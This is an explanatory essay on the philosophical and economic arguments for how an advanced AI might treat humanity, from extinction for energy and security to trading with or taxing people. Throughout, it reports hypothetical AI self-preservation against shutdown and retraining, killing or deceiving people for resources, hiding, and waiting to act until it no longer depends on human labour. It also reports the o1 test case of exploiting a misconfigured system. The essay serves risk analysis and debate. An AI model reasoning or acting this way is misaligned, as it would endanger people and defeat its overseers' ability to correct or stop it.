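# Why an advanced AI might destroy, use, leave or ignore humanity

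## What it means for an AI to have a reason to harm people

Since the 2000s, philosophers and computer scientists have argued about how an artificial intelligence (AI) far more capable than people would treat them. Some expect it to kill everyone. Others expect it to keep people as workers or trading partners, move off into space, spare people out of mild goodwill, or stay hidden in computer networks. Some also consider whether it might be cruel. Much of the disagreement is about which goals such an AI would have and what those goals would give it reason to do to people.

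A single goal can lead an AI to treat people in several of these ways. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Bostrom (2012) imagined an AI that values nothing except calculating the decimals of pi. More computers would let it calculate more decimals, so it might kill people while clearing them off land it wanted for data centres and power stations. While it still needed technicians to repair the computers, it might keep people working instead. It might leave Earth, since most matter and energy lies elsewhere and, as *Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off Earth Autonomy* (2026) points out, a machine civilisation does not need Earth-like conditions. If it expected to lose an open conflict, it might hide by quietly copying itself across other people's computers. If training had also left it with a faint wish for people to do well, it might spare them even if that meant calculating slightly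 fewer decimals. Only this last outcome requires an addition to the AI's goal; the others depend on what the AI can do and how far people can help or obstruct it.

### Goals, reasons and motives

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) distinguishes reasons that favour an action from the reasons for which someone actually acts. On a desire-based account of the first kind, a fact gives you a reason to act if it helps explain why the action would achieve something you want. The fact that there will be dancing at a party gives Ronnie, who wants to dance, a reason to go. The debate about AI uses a similar notion, in which a fact gives an AI a reason to do something if it makes the action serve the AI's goals. The AI's motive is whichever goal steers its conduct in practice. An AI could have a reason to kill in this sense without being justified in killing.

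An AI could have a reason to harm people without having feelings. The computer scientist Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, defined an intelligent system as one that pursues a goal by taking the actions most likely to achieve it, whether engineers build it from neural networks, theorem provers or anything else. The arguments that an AI might harm people depend only on this kind of goal-directed behaviour. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, likewise hold that catastrophe requires neither consciousness nor hostility, because a system's effects depend on what it can do, what people permit it to do, who uses it and which safeguards surround it. Saying that an AI "wants" something is therefore shorthand for a pattern in its choices.

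A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it wants because it helps achieve a final goal. For the AI that calculates pi, calculating decimals is the final goal and getting electricity is an instrumental one.

Bostrom argues that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, so a highly intelligent machine could have a pointless one. He calls this the orthogonality thesis. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to achieve ends. The philosopher Derek Parfit described a man who cares about his future pains unless they will fall on a Tuesday. Bostrom allows that such a man may be irrational, but says he could still be a superb planner. Similarly, he argues, even if there are moral truths that would move any fully rational being, a machine might plan brilliantly but lack whatever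 faculty it takes to grasp them.

Bostrom states some limits to the thesis. A very simple system could not store very complicated goals, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. The thesis is also about what is possible, so it does not imply that engineers could easily give a machine the goal of their choice.

Orthogonality allows for an indifferent AI, one that gives no weight, for or against, to people's survival and welfare. Indifference is narrower than misalignment, because a misaligned AI, whose goals conflict with what its developers intended, might still have some distorted concern for people. An indifferent AI could take people into account when planning without caring about them. The essay *But why would the AI kill us*, which starts from an AI with no concern for humanity, describes people as a store of usable energy and as possible builders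 of a rival AI.

### Instrumental convergence

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different final goals would pursue some of the same instrumental goals, such as survival and resources. If it is true, some of an unfamiliar AI's behaviour would be predictable even though final goals can vary widely. Omohundro put forward an early version in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007, published in a conference volume in 2008). He argued that sufficiently advanced AIs of any design will have certain drives, meaning "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". On his account, such systems will tend to study their own workings and improve them. They will make their goals explicit as a utility function, a rule that assigns a number to every outcome, and will try to act as economically rational agents. They will protect the utility function from alteration and their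 measure of success from corruption. They will also protect themselves, acquire resources and use them efficiently.

Omohundro's case for the drive towards rationality starts from inconsistent preferences. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles, using up fuel without ending up any better off by their own preferences, and a rival can exploit them. An AI that can rewrite itself has reason to remove such flaws and so become an agent that maximises expected utility. For each available action, such an agent multiplies the utility of every possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results, then picks the action with the highest total.

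*Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) discusses a chess robot whose utility depends on how many games it wins against good players. Suppose the robot expects to win 1,000 more games if it keeps running, but there is a one in ten chance that its owner will unplug it before the next game. It then expects 900 wins. If it could prevent the unplugging by spending time worth 20 games, it would do so, because it would then expect 980 wins. The calculation doesn't include the owner's welfare. If the owner keeps trying to unplug it, Omohundro argues, the robot has a reason to stop the owner permanently, because its utility function has no penalty for murder.

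Bostrom gave the thesis its usual wording. He calls an instrumental goal convergent if reaching it would make success more likely for agents with many different final goals, in many different circumstances. He infers that many intelligent agents will probably pursue such goals. He avoids the word "drive" because it suggests a psychological urge. Most people, for example, have good instrumental reasons to fill in their tax returns but no drive to do it. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, doubts that a goal's usefulness to agents shows they will pursue it, and *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) objects to the picture of a mind with one overriding goal.

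Bostrom names five convergent goals, and people bear on every one of them.

The most familiar reason is self-preservation. An agent with a goal for the future can usually do more to achieve it if the agent continues to exist. Scientific American gives the example of a robot told only to fetch coffee. The robot has an incentive to disable its own off switch because it can't fetch coffee once it is switched off. People keep an AI running by supplying electricity and replacing worn-out hardware, but they are also a threat to it whenever they can switch it off.

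Bostrom regards keeping one's final goals as even more basic than survival. Software that can copy itself has little reason to protect any particular machine, so long as something with the same goals carries on, but a successor with different goals would work for something else. Omohundro's chess robot would resist an engineer who tried to make it value checkers too, since it would then play less chess. Developers obstruct goal preservation whenever they retrain a system, and they serve it when they protect the system's files from intruders. An agent can also have a reason to change its final goals because of other people. If nobody trusts it, it might adopt promise-keeping as a final goal, and let others verify the change, to win deals it could not otherwise get.

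Better thinking and better information improve most plans, and people can supply an AI with both. Bostrom notes that an agent with reliable experts to consult may have little need for knowledge of its own. But people can also limit an AI's computing power or forbid it to change its own code, and Omohundro expects a capable system to treat such restrictions as problems to solve.

Better technology lets the agent get more of what it values from the same inputs. People run the laboratories and factories that produce this technology, but they can also oppose it, as the Luddite weavers opposed mechanised looms. Bostrom thinks the weavers may have had sound instrumental reasons for doing so.

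The need for resources could also give an AI a reason to harm people. Matter, energy, space and time are useful for nearly any project, including some modest ones. Bostrom argues that an AI that wanted exactly 32 paperclips could keep using extra resources to check that it had really made 32, as long as checking didn't sacrifice anything else it cared about. People own or occupy much of what an AI could reach first, and Omohundro lists the ways to get it from them as "trade, manipulation, theft, domination, or murder". Such an AI would benefit from people who sell it resources or who mine and build for pay, but it would compete with people who refuse or who need the same land and electricity.

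### Physical reach and the AI's dependence on people

An AI's goals endanger people only to the extent that it can act on them. Physical reach is the ability to change the physical world, either through robots, factories and connected devices or through people who act for the AI. In the published debate *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, for example, Ajeya Cotra and Timothy B. Lee discuss workers who wear cameras and earpieces while an AI tells them exactly what to do. Cotra works at METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Lee writes about AI and robotics.

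Whether an AI has a reason to harm people depends partly on how much it relies on their work. A dependent AI needs people to run the power stations, chip factories and mines behind its computers. A self-sufficient AI can maintain and expand all of this without them. In the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, Cotra proposed a test for self-sufficiency, which is whether AIs could go on making copies of themselves indefinitely if every human suddenly died. They would have to repair the power supply, dig up quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and find new materials as old sources ran out. Cotra thinks it more likely than not that AIs will pass this test within ten years. Lee's median estimate is fifty years, partly because robots are costly to build and repair, and partly because so much industrial knowledge exists only in the heads of people who run particular machines.

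At the third stage people cannot resist the AI at all, whereas an AI that is merely self-sufficient might still lose a war. In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra describes a point well past self-sufficiency at which removing people from chip-making, power generation and the rest of AI production would raise output. By then every country would rely on a fully automated military, and AIs could trivially take over the world if they wanted to. The stages need not arrive in this order. Cotra considers it plausible that AIs could seize lasting control while they still depended on people for key physical tasks.

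An AI whose goal is to calculate pi has reason to treat people differently as it becomes less dependent on them and harder for them to stop. While people run the power stations, killing them would end the calculation, so the AI has reason to be useful to them, or at least to keep them working by paying or threatening them. Once it can look after its own hardware, it no longer needs them, but they can still bomb its data centres. Depending on its odds, it might attack, bargain, move out of range or lie low. When people can no longer resist, its choice depends on whether they occupy anything it could use, how hard they would be to remove and whether it cares about them at all. Good behaviour at an early stage is therefore weak evidence of how it will behave later. Bostrom warns that an AI which cooperates because cooperation yields more decimals would "instantly take a sinister turn" once it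 expected more decimals from destroying humanity.

### Harm as a side effect, a means or an end

Harm can be a means to an agent's goal or a side effect of pursuing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* illustrates the difference with two bombers. A tactical bomber attacks a military target, foreseeing that civilians will die as a side effect. A terror bomber kills the same number of civilians as a means of weakening the enemy's resolve. Moral philosophers use these cases to ask which killings are permissible. The distinction also matters for predicting an AI's behavior because it indicates what would make the harm stop.

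*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) gives an example of mass death as a side effect. In its scenario, robots come to do nearly all the world's production and consumption, farmland earns more under solar panels than under crops, and most people starve although nobody set out to kill them. This kind of harm would stop if the machines had an equally good place for the panels, or if they valued human lives enough to accept a worse one.

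The chess robot that kills its owner does harm as a means, and so would an AI that forced people to work in its mines. The robot would have no further reason to harm its owner once the owner stopped being a threat, and the AI would have no further reason to force people to work once they stopped being useful. It can be unclear whether a harm is a means or a side effect. An AI that took living people apart for the energy in their bodies would have a use for the material but not for the deaths themselves, and philosophers disagree about whether a harm so closely tied to the means counts as intended.

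Harm is an end when the agent wants it for its own sake. The main example is spite, a final preference for frustrating the preferences of others. A spiteful AI might give up resources or run risks to hurt people. Critch and Tsimerman count both killing as a means and killing as an end as intent to kill, but the two require different motives. An indifferent AI could kill as a side effect or as a means, but not as an end, because it neither wants people to suffer and die nor wants to avoid it.

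## The view that an indifferent AI would destroy humanity for resources and safety

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares are the best-known defenders of the view that an indifferent AI would kill everyone. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Soares is its president. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) is about superintelligence, meaning AI that is much more capable than any person at almost every mental task. According to *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, a critical review in The Argument, one of the book's premises is that a superintelligence would almost surely want something that destroys people as a side effect.

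The AI in this argument has no grudge against people. AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) compares humans to orangutans, whose forests people clear for land even though most people wish them no harm. MIRI's *The Problem* describes an AI whose goal is to move a ball up a hill, and which treats people in its way as obstacles in the same sense as a wall. MIRI's leaders put the chance of human extinction above 90% unless governments intervene aggressively and soon. Yudkowsky and Soares don't claim certainty, however. *So there’s at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, part of the online supplement to their book, compares the book's title to a warning shouted at a friend about to drink poison.

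In the blog post *But why would the AI kill us*, Soares argued that an AI with no interest in people would still have two reasons to kill them, to get energy and to stop them from building a rival AI. In the comments, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano disputed much of the post but added a third danger, the by-products of very fast industrial growth.

### The energy in living things and in sunlight

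Living things store energy, so an AI could burn forests, crops, animals and people as fuel to think faster or develop technology sooner. Soares adds that a small head start might matter a lot to an AI that wanted distant galaxies, because the universe is expanding and some of those galaxies are moving out of reach.

Soares recalled, with a warning that he hadn't checked the figure for years, that burning a square metre of living matter yields about ten times as much energy as a square metre of sunlight provides in a day. For land, the figure holds up. Bar-On, Phillips and Milo (2018), in *The biomass distribution on Earth*, took a census of life by weight, and the database BioNumbers lists their estimate of the carbon in all living things as about 550 billion tonnes. Plant matter releases roughly 40 megajoules for each kilogram of carbon in it, so burning everything alive would release about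 2 × 10²² joules. Other sources would supply the same amount of energy in these times:

| Source of energy | Time to supply as much energy as all living matter holds |
|---|---|
| Everything that powers the world economy today | about 35 years |
| Sunlight reaching the land | about 9 days |
| All the sunlight that Earth intercepts | about a day and a half |
| The Sun's total output | about 0.06 milliseconds |

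Living matter would be a large store of fuel for an AI still running on today's power stations, but worth almost nothing to one with collectors around the Sun. People account for only about a ten-thousandth of the carbon in living matter, and all human bodies together hold about as much energy as the land receives from the Sun in a minute or two. Human bodies would therefore be a very minor source of energy. This doesn't refute Soares, who points out that an AI could harvest both the Sun and living things. An indifferent AI would only need to get more energy out of living matter than it spent collecting it.

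Sunlight is a much bigger resource. *On Eating the Sun* points out that the Sun contains the vast majority of the mass within four light-years of Earth, and computers need mass and energy. An AI might surround the Sun with a Dyson sphere, a shell or swarm of collectors. Soares expects Earth to freeze if that happens, but it might not, because collectors inside Earth's orbit would give off waste heat as infrared, some of which would reach Earth. Crops can't grow on infrared, so people would still need the AI to let some visible light through.

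An AI that captured the Sun's light would lose very little of it by leaving a gap for Earth. At Earth's distance from the Sun, *d*, sunlight is spread over a sphere of area 4π*d*². Earth, with radius *r*, blocks a disc of area π*r*², so its share of the light is *r*²/4*d*². With a radius of 6.4 million metres and a distance of 150 billion metres, that is about 4.5 parts in ten billion.

Some effective accelerationists, who want AI to advance as fast as possible, conclude that superintelligences would leave Earth alone because the solar system is so large. Yudkowsky (2024), in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, replied by comparing Earth's sunlight to a billionaire's money. Earth receives about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light. The same share of the $170 billion fortune of Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods magnate, is about $77. Arnault could easily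 afford to give $77 to anyone who asks, but he doesn't, because he would also have to want to. Even if he spent his entire fortune at random in sums of $77, he could make only about two billion of the far larger number of possible purchases.

Yudkowsky's essay uses Arnault as an example to argue that you can't tell from the size of a fortune whether its owner will spend any of it on you. Critics in the comments pointed out that Arnault has given roughly $100 million to charity, so a very rich agent may well spend a little on others. This is a fair criticism of the example, but it doesn't refute Yudkowsky's narrower point.

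Given these numbers, the argument depends mostly on the AI's indifference. An AI that could capture all the Sun's light would have far more reason to take the light people live on than their bodies, since the light would be worth more within two days. But that light would be a tiny fraction of what the AI captured, so an AI that cared even slightly about people could leave it to them, while an indifferent AI would have no reason to.

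### Death as a by-product of industrial growth

An AI could make Earth uninhabitable long before it built anything around the Sun. In the comments on *But why would the AI kill us*, Christiano called the by-products of rapid industrialisation a more important and more plausible danger than a Dyson sphere. He wrote that developing as fast as possible would wreck the human habitat and kill many people as a side effect.

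Heat from an AI's industry could be enough to destroy humanity. Nearly all the energy that factories and computers use ends up as heat, which Earth can shed only by radiating it into space. The world economy now uses about 20 trillion watts, while Earth absorbs 6,000 times as much from sunlight, about 120,000 trillion watts. If industry released as much heat as the planet absorbs from the Sun, Earth would have to radiate twice as much as it does now. Radiation rises with the fourth power of temperature, so the average temperature would have to rise by about 19% on the absolute scale, or roughly 50°C. Crops would fail well before that. An automated economy that doubled its energy use every year would reach this level in about thirteen years.

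Pollution could kill people in a similar way. Factories run by people have to leave workers and neighbours with breathable air and drinkable water. Robots need neither, so an indifferent AI would keep the air only as clean as its machines required. Industry would also take up land, as in Critch and Tsimerman's scenario, where solar panels replace crops.

Causing human extinction by overheating the planet would require much less of an AI than capturing the Sun. One commenter objected to the idea of taking people apart for their atoms because the extremely efficient nanotechnology it requires may be impossible. Ordinary factories could overheat the planet, provided the AI could build enough of them and people couldn't stop it.

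The AI would have some reason of its own to limit the heat, because computers are harder to cool in a hot climate. But machines can work in heat that would kill people and crops, so the AI might limit it too late to save them. It could also move its heaviest industry into space. Christiano guesses that keeping Earth livable would delay an AI's growth by about a month. An indifferent AI would avoid even that delay if it gained anything by going faster, and Christiano thinks AIs at war with one another would gain the most.

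### The danger of a rival AI

Soares argues that people could also threaten the AI by building a second superintelligence, since they had just built the first. The second AI might stand a chance against the first even if people alone might not. The first AI could protect itself by making all of its infrastructure strong enough to withstand any newcomer, or by watching everyone closely enough to stop them building one. Soares thinks killing people would be easier than doing either, because some of them would be clever and would work to get round the surveillance.

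The AI would kill people to protect itself from a rival they might build. These deaths would be harder to prevent than deaths from heat or lost sunlight, because the AI would still have a reason to kill even if it found plenty of energy elsewhere. It would lose that reason only if people became unable to build a rival, or if it could stop them more easily in some other way.

Christiano replied in the comments on Soares's post that an AI could protect itself from humanity with fewer resources. He wrote that even a moderately advanced civilisation could use much less than a trillionth of its resources to bring the chance of serious trouble from humanity well below one in a billion. Carl Shulman, who also writes about advanced AI, suggested that each person could have several superintelligent AI police, which could also look after the person's home and control the local machinery. He thinks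 they wouldn't use much energy compared with human bodies.

A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people use about 800 billion watts. If policing them took ten times as much power, it would still use only about one part in fifty trillion of the Sun's output.

Soares didn't dispute the estimates. He answered that the exchange had turned to whether an AI would care about people even a tiny bit, whereas his post was about an AI that doesn't care at all. Even if guarding people took few resources, that AI would do it only if killing them took more, after subtracting the land and light it would gain from their deaths.

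This answer is sound but incomplete, because the strength of the AI's reason to kill people depends on how powerful it is when it compares killing them with guarding them. An AI that already controlled the solar system could do either using almost none of its resources, so the fear of a rival would add little to its other reasons for killing. An AI that had just become self-sufficient would have more to fear, because it couldn't yet watch billions of people and they could still attack its data centres. Christiano accepts that killing most people might be the easiest way for a fairly weak AI to win a conflict.

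Attacking would be a serious risk for the same AI, though, because a failed attack would turn every government against it. It might also be able to prevent a rival without killing everyone. Nobody can train a superintelligence without advanced chips and a great deal of electricity, and destroying the chip factories and large data centres would leave most people alive. The survivors could eventually rebuild these facilities, so the AI would have to keep watching them, and Soares's doubts about surveillance would still apply. But the world would be much poorer, which would make a large new chip factory hard to hide.

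### Several reasons and the comparison with horses

Soares calls the conclusion overdetermined, meaning that more than one reason is sufficient for it. If the AI had no use for living matter, it would still have a use for sunlight, and if it left the Sun alone, it would still have a reason to prevent a rival. Refuting one of these reasons therefore doesn't show that people would be safe. But all of the reasons assume that the AI is indifferent, so evidence that it cared about people would weaken them all. Adding more such reasons doesn't make indifference more likely.

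A common objection is that people don't wipe out every animal that takes up space. They keep huge numbers of cows, for example, without caring much about them. Soares answers that people keep cows because they can't yet turn the same matter into anything more useful, and that the number of cows might collapse once laboratories can grow meat cheaply. The number of horses fell sharply after the invention of the car. He argues that an AI would likewise have a use for people only until it could rearrange their atoms into something better, such as a machine that works without pay.

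Yudkowsky and Soares build much of their case on the idea that people are almost never the most efficient solution to a problem. *Resources for Chapter 5*, in their book's online supplement, gives this as one of its two central points. Yudkowsky adds that it isn't always profitable to give a horse enough hay to live on. A person's work could likewise have some value to an AI but be worth less than the food, land and sunlight that keep the person alive.

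The comparison with horses is good evidence that being useful protects a species only until something else does the job better, but it is weaker evidence that everyone would die. Although owners sent many horses to slaughter, the population also shrank over decades because they bred fewer. Horses also still exist in large numbers. Soares says this is because some people like having them around, and he accepts that an AI wouldn't kill people if it liked having them around more than it liked whatever it could make from them.

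### Why the AI would want so much energy

An indifferent AI might take only a modest amount of energy, and its need for resources would then put people in little danger. Yudkowsky acknowledges that his argument depends on at least one superintelligence going on to take all the sunlight. His simplest reason for expecting one is that AI companies want systems that can cure cancer and make scientific discoveries. If OpenAI built an AI that escaped into the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothered nobody, he writes, the company would call it a failure and build another. He also thinks that training an AI on harder and harder problems will make it more tenacious.

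He cites a security test of o1, a model that OpenAI released in 2024, as an early sign. The model had to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden text, but the software had failed to start. The model found a misconfigured control system on the computer that ran the test and used it to launch a new copy of the software, with an instruction to print the hidden text. This is good evidence that training can produce persistence, but much weaker evidence about how much energy an AI would seek, because the task had a definite end.

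Yudkowsky also gives two technical reasons. An AI content with a modest result might find that the easiest way to get it is to build a successor that doesn't limit its effort. Training might also leave an AI with a jumble of a hundred goals. If even one had no limit in space, time or effort, the AI could always do slightly better by using more energy. Bostrom's example of an AI that keeps checking whether it has made exactly 32 paperclips shows how easily a goal can lack a natural stopping point.

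The argument from a jumble of goals can also count against the claim that an AI would be indifferent to people. If training leaves an AI with a hundred goals that nobody planned, one of them might concern people. Christiano similarly says that minds seem to form preferences in messy ways, and that he knows of no plausible account of AI psychology that makes complete indifference close to certain.

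### An AI that does not care at all

After the exchange with Christiano and Shulman, Soares added a note to the start of *But why would the AI kill us* saying that the post is about an AI that is "truly indifferent to humanity". He agrees that showing AI will probably kill everyone also requires the premise that AI is unlikely to care about people at all, which the post states but doesn't defend in depth. He thinks that making an AI care even a tiny bit, in a way that would last as it grew more capable, is almost as hard as the whole problem of giving it the goals its developers intend. *Won’t AIs care at least a little about humans?*, in the book's supplement, adds that an AI might care in the wrong way, for instance by preserving people only after altering them to suit its own tastes.

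Shulman objected that an indifferent AI could still have reasons to keep some people alive, such as trade, science, or worry about how other powerful beings would react if it killed them. Soares partly agrees. He finds it plausible that an AI would record the state of people's brains and sell the recordings to aliens, and he doesn't confidently rule out a small future of that sort for humanity. But in every plausible future he can see for humanity after such a takeover, people would first go through something he would call death.

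## The view that an AI would keep people because it needs or trades with them

An AI with no concern for people might still keep them alive because their work is useful to it. Today's AI systems would soon stop running without human labour, so an AI that wanted to keep existing would have a strong reason not to kill everyone. Some writers think people would remain useful even after that dependence ended, because a far more capable AI could gain by trading with or taxing them. Both arguments depend on whether people's work is worth more to the AI than the resources needed to keep them alive.

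### What AI systems need from people

People build and maintain almost everything that AI runs on. *GenAI's Human Infrastructure Challenge*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, estimates that each megawatt of new data centre capacity takes about five person-years of work, and each megawatt of new generating capacity about six. A one-gigawatt data centre with its own power supply would therefore take roughly 11,000 person-years to build. Electricians alone would spend about 1.8 million hours on the data centre. In the lowest CSIS scenario, the United States needs roughly 63,000 more skilled workers than normal growth would require.

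Chip factories also depend on knowledge that nobody has written down. In the debate between Cotra and Lee, Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but the machines and textbooks remained, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Other essential workers are scattered around the world, in mines, up telephone poles and in the crawl spaces where cables run. Cotra guesses that sustaining today's AI systems takes tens of millions of people, and Lee agrees.

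An AI also needs people because it can't legally own land, open a bank account or sign a contract in its own name. A person or a company has to do these things for it. An AI that had already seized power could ignore the law, but one still gathering resources would have to persuade, pay or deceive someone with legal standing.

### Robots and the date of self-sufficiency

To become self-sufficient, AIs would need machines that could do all of this work, including rare jobs such as repairing a power grid after a geomagnetic storm. Factories are now making humanoid robots in large numbers. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) compares three counts of shipments for the first half of 2026. Two research firms counted about 19,000 and 22,000 robots worldwide, while a Chinese industry alliance counted over 30,000 from Chinese companies alone. The firm that counted 22,000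 found that shipments had nearly quadrupled in a year. Starting from about 44,000 in 2026, annual shipments would pass ten million in 2030 if they kept quadrupling each year, or in 2034 if they only doubled.

These robots can't yet replace many workers. Salvador (2026), in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, reports that the robot maker Figure tested its machines on tidying living rooms, folding towels and making beds in 30 homes they had never been in. They finished the whole task in 56% of trials, compared with 9% for a version trained without the company's data on human behaviour. That is fast progress, but robots that fail at housework almost half the time are a long way from repairing high-voltage lines by themselves. Executives quoted in *China's humanoid robots aren't smart enough to take your job* (2026) say the robots struggle with anything outside their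 programmed routines. According to Li (2026), in *China's humanoid robot race, Part 1*, companies can mass-produce humanoids, but it is still unclear whether the robots will be reliable and cheap enough to be worth buying.

Cotra and Lee disagree about what limits robots. Cotra suspects the main problem is their brains, so better AI could make existing bodies much more useful. Lee emphasizes their bodies more. Human hands have many touch sensors and heal when cut, whereas a robot whose elbow motor wears out every week would cost too much to run. Lee also expects companies to prefer simpler machines that do 95% to 99% of a job, with a person hired to do the rest. Even after someone builds a humanoid as capable as a person, Lee thinks factories would need another 10 to 20 years to make the hundred million or more that the world would need.

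Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, sides with Cotra. Binder (2026) points out in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that people have used remote-controlled arms to handle radioactive material since the 1940s, so machines can do skilled physical work when something intelligent controls them. Using American data on what 402 industries buy from one another, Binder estimates that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year. If one task in twenty still needed a person, workers freed from the other nineteen could do it, and production could grow twentyfold before labour ran short.

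Binder's calculation assumes an AI can already do any remote job at a competitive cost, so it is little help in predicting when AI will become self-sufficient. It does weaken Lee's argument from scale, because robots could help build more robots. Lee's points about repair and unwritten knowledge are stronger. Cotra replies that companies will train AIs on that knowledge because it is profitable, and that a sufficiently intelligent system could work out the rest by trial and error. Cotra also considers a route to self-sufficiency without humanoid robots, in which a superintelligence directs laboratory work on tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves.

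### Why a dependent AI would have reason to wait

An AI that killed everyone before it could maintain its own hardware would destroy itself. Copying itself to other computers wouldn't help, since they all need electricity and spare parts. This is a strong reason for restraint because it applies to nearly any AI whose goal requires it to exist for a long time, whether or not it cares about people. It wouldn't restrain an AI that could achieve its goal in a single act, or one that wrongly believed it could survive without people.

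An AI's need for human workers protects most individuals much less well than it protects humanity as a whole. If the AI needed tens of millions of workers, they would make up about one per cent of humanity or less. Those workers rely on farmers, doctors, teachers and many others, so the AI couldn't kill the other 99% without wrecking the supply chains it depended on. But it might still accept a war or a famine that left the important industries running.

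An AI that depends on people also has a reason to become less dependent on them. Planned Obsolescence suggests that a misaligned AI attempting a takeover today would be trying to become more self-sufficient, which people could watch for, but its steps might be hard to tell from ordinary business. Cotra expects AI companies and chip makers to automate their own production as fast as they can to save time and money. An AI might only have to behave well until this automation removed its reason for keeping people alive.

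That reason would fade gradually. In a later post, Planned Obsolescence uses "adequacy" for the point at which machines can barely keep an industry going by themselves. An AI at that point could survive without people, but it would still lose most of its output if it killed them. At what Cotra calls "parity", losing all the people would do less damage than losing all the AIs. Removing people raises output only at the last stage, "supremacy", which computers have already reached in chess. A patient AI would therefore have some reason to keep people well after it became self-sufficient. If output doubled every year, as Binder estimates, this period might last only a few years.

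### Comparative advantage

Two parties can both gain from trade even when one is better at everything. Suppose that in a day an AI's robot can assemble 50 circuit boards or clean 10 solar panels, while a person can assemble one board or clean five panels. For each panel the robot cleans, it assembles five fewer boards. If a person cleans five panels instead, the robot saves half a day and assembles 25 more boards. The AI gains if it gives the person fewer than 25 boards for that work, and the person gains if they receive more than the one board they could have made. The person has what economists call a comparative advantage in cleaning panels, because they give up fewer boards per panel than the robot does, even though the robot cleans faster.

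A common reply to the view that an AI would trade with people is that people don't trade with ants. In *We Don't Trade With Ants*, Grace (2023), of the research group AI Impacts, argues that ants could do many jobs people would pay for, such as clearing pipes, chasing pests off crops or carrying glue into cracks. By Grace's estimates, they could also clean the floor of a small cafeteria for less than a human cleaner, who charges about $35 an hour in the United States. A colony of a million ants eats about two kilograms of food a day, which would cost around $3 in sugar, and Grace supposes that $5 would be enough to draw them away from foraging. Meat ants can strip a 1.5-kilogram bandicoot in perhaps three weeks, or about 70 grams a day, which is more than the crumbs Grace guesses fall on the cafeteria floor.

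Grace concludes that trade with ants fails because people can't tell them what they want or what they would give in return, and because an ant may be unable to remember a bargain for five minutes. People and AIs can already talk to each other, so this obstacle wouldn't apply. People also wouldn't need to understand most of an AI's ideas to trade with it, just as it would be worth offering ants a plate of honey to leave the house even if they could understand little else.

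Language makes trade possible, but the other party must still have something worth buying. Grace accepts that ants can do things people can't, and that people may eventually be unable to do anything an AI can't. People would then be less useful to an AI than talking ants would be to people. Grace wonders whether an AI might keep trading with ants for longer than with people. The essay refutes the claim that the powerful never gain by dealing with the weak, but leaves open how long people's work would be worth its cost.

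### When a person's work no longer pays for their keep

Comparative advantage doesn't guarantee a wage that someone can live on. Binder expects a mass-produced humanoid robot to cost tens of thousands of dollars, and calculates that a $30,000 robot doing the work of someone paid $30 an hour would pay for itself in six weeks of round-the-clock use. If the robot lasts three years, it costs about $1.14 an hour, ignoring electricity and repairs, so an AI would pay at most about $9 for a person's eight-hour day. If the food, land and energy keeping that person alive would be worth $6 a day to the AI in some other use, the AI would gain about $3 a day by keeping the person.

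The Chinese company Unitree already sells a child-sized humanoid robot for around $13,500. If a robot at that price could do the same job, the person's day of work would be worth about $4 to the AI. The AI would then lose $2 a day by keeping them, even though they would work as well as before and might still have a comparative advantage in some task. Yudkowsky makes the same point in his remark about the cost of a horse's hay.

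Feeding a human worker could also take up land that an AI would rather use to power machines. The world has about a fifth of a hectare of cropland per person. Solar panels on that area would supply roughly 20 kilowatts on average, enough to run about forty robots that each use half a kilowatt. An AI could put its first panels in deserts, but it might want the cropland as its industry spread. People who owned the land could rent it out and buy food with the money, but only if the AI respected their ownership.

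### A model of trading and stealing

The economist Henry A. Thompson set out to show that even an AI that did not respect property might leave people with something. Marginal Revolution's *Some Economics of Artificial Super Intelligence* (2025) welcomed Thompson's paper as the sort of formal model that people predicting disaster had failed to produce. In the model, a misaligned superintelligence wants a resource that people produce, zinc in Thompson's example. The AI's final goal is unknown, but it always chooses the most efficient way to get what it wants. In a single encounter, it gains more by stealing zinc than by buying it. Thompson considers four situations, each worse for people than the last.

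| Situation | What could restrain the AI | What the AI does if restrained |
|---|---|---|
| A government can punish the AI | Punishing it costs people less than the theft would | Buys the zinc |
| People can't punish the AI but can move to a rival AI's territory | The AI values future income enough | Takes a limited share |
| One AI rules everyone and nobody can leave | The AI values future income enough | Taxes people |
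| The AI has only one chance to take anything | People produce only what they need unless paid first | Pays in advance |

The AI trades only in the first and last cases. In the others it steals with restraint, because people who lose everything will flee or stop producing. Let *S* be what the AI gets by taking everything now, *s* the smaller amount it can get in each later period after doing so, and *T* the tax it could instead collect in every period. Let *d*, a number between 0 and 1, measure how much the AI values income one period later compared with income now. Taxing is at least as good as stealing when

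*d*(*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T*.

The left side is the future loss from stealing, and the right side is the immediate gain. If the AI could take 100 tonnes now and 10 in each later period, or collect 40 in every period, it would tax people if *d* were at least two-thirds. The condition is the same when people can flee to a rival. In the last situation, the AI pays in advance if zinc delivered later is worth more to it than the gain from ignoring people. Otherwise, it leaves them alone with the little they produce.

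Thompson concludes that a superintelligence would confiscate everything only if enforcement, escape and patience all failed. Thompson argues that it would probably be patient because it can back itself up and has no natural lifespan. It might bind itself to a fixed tax rate so that people would produce more.

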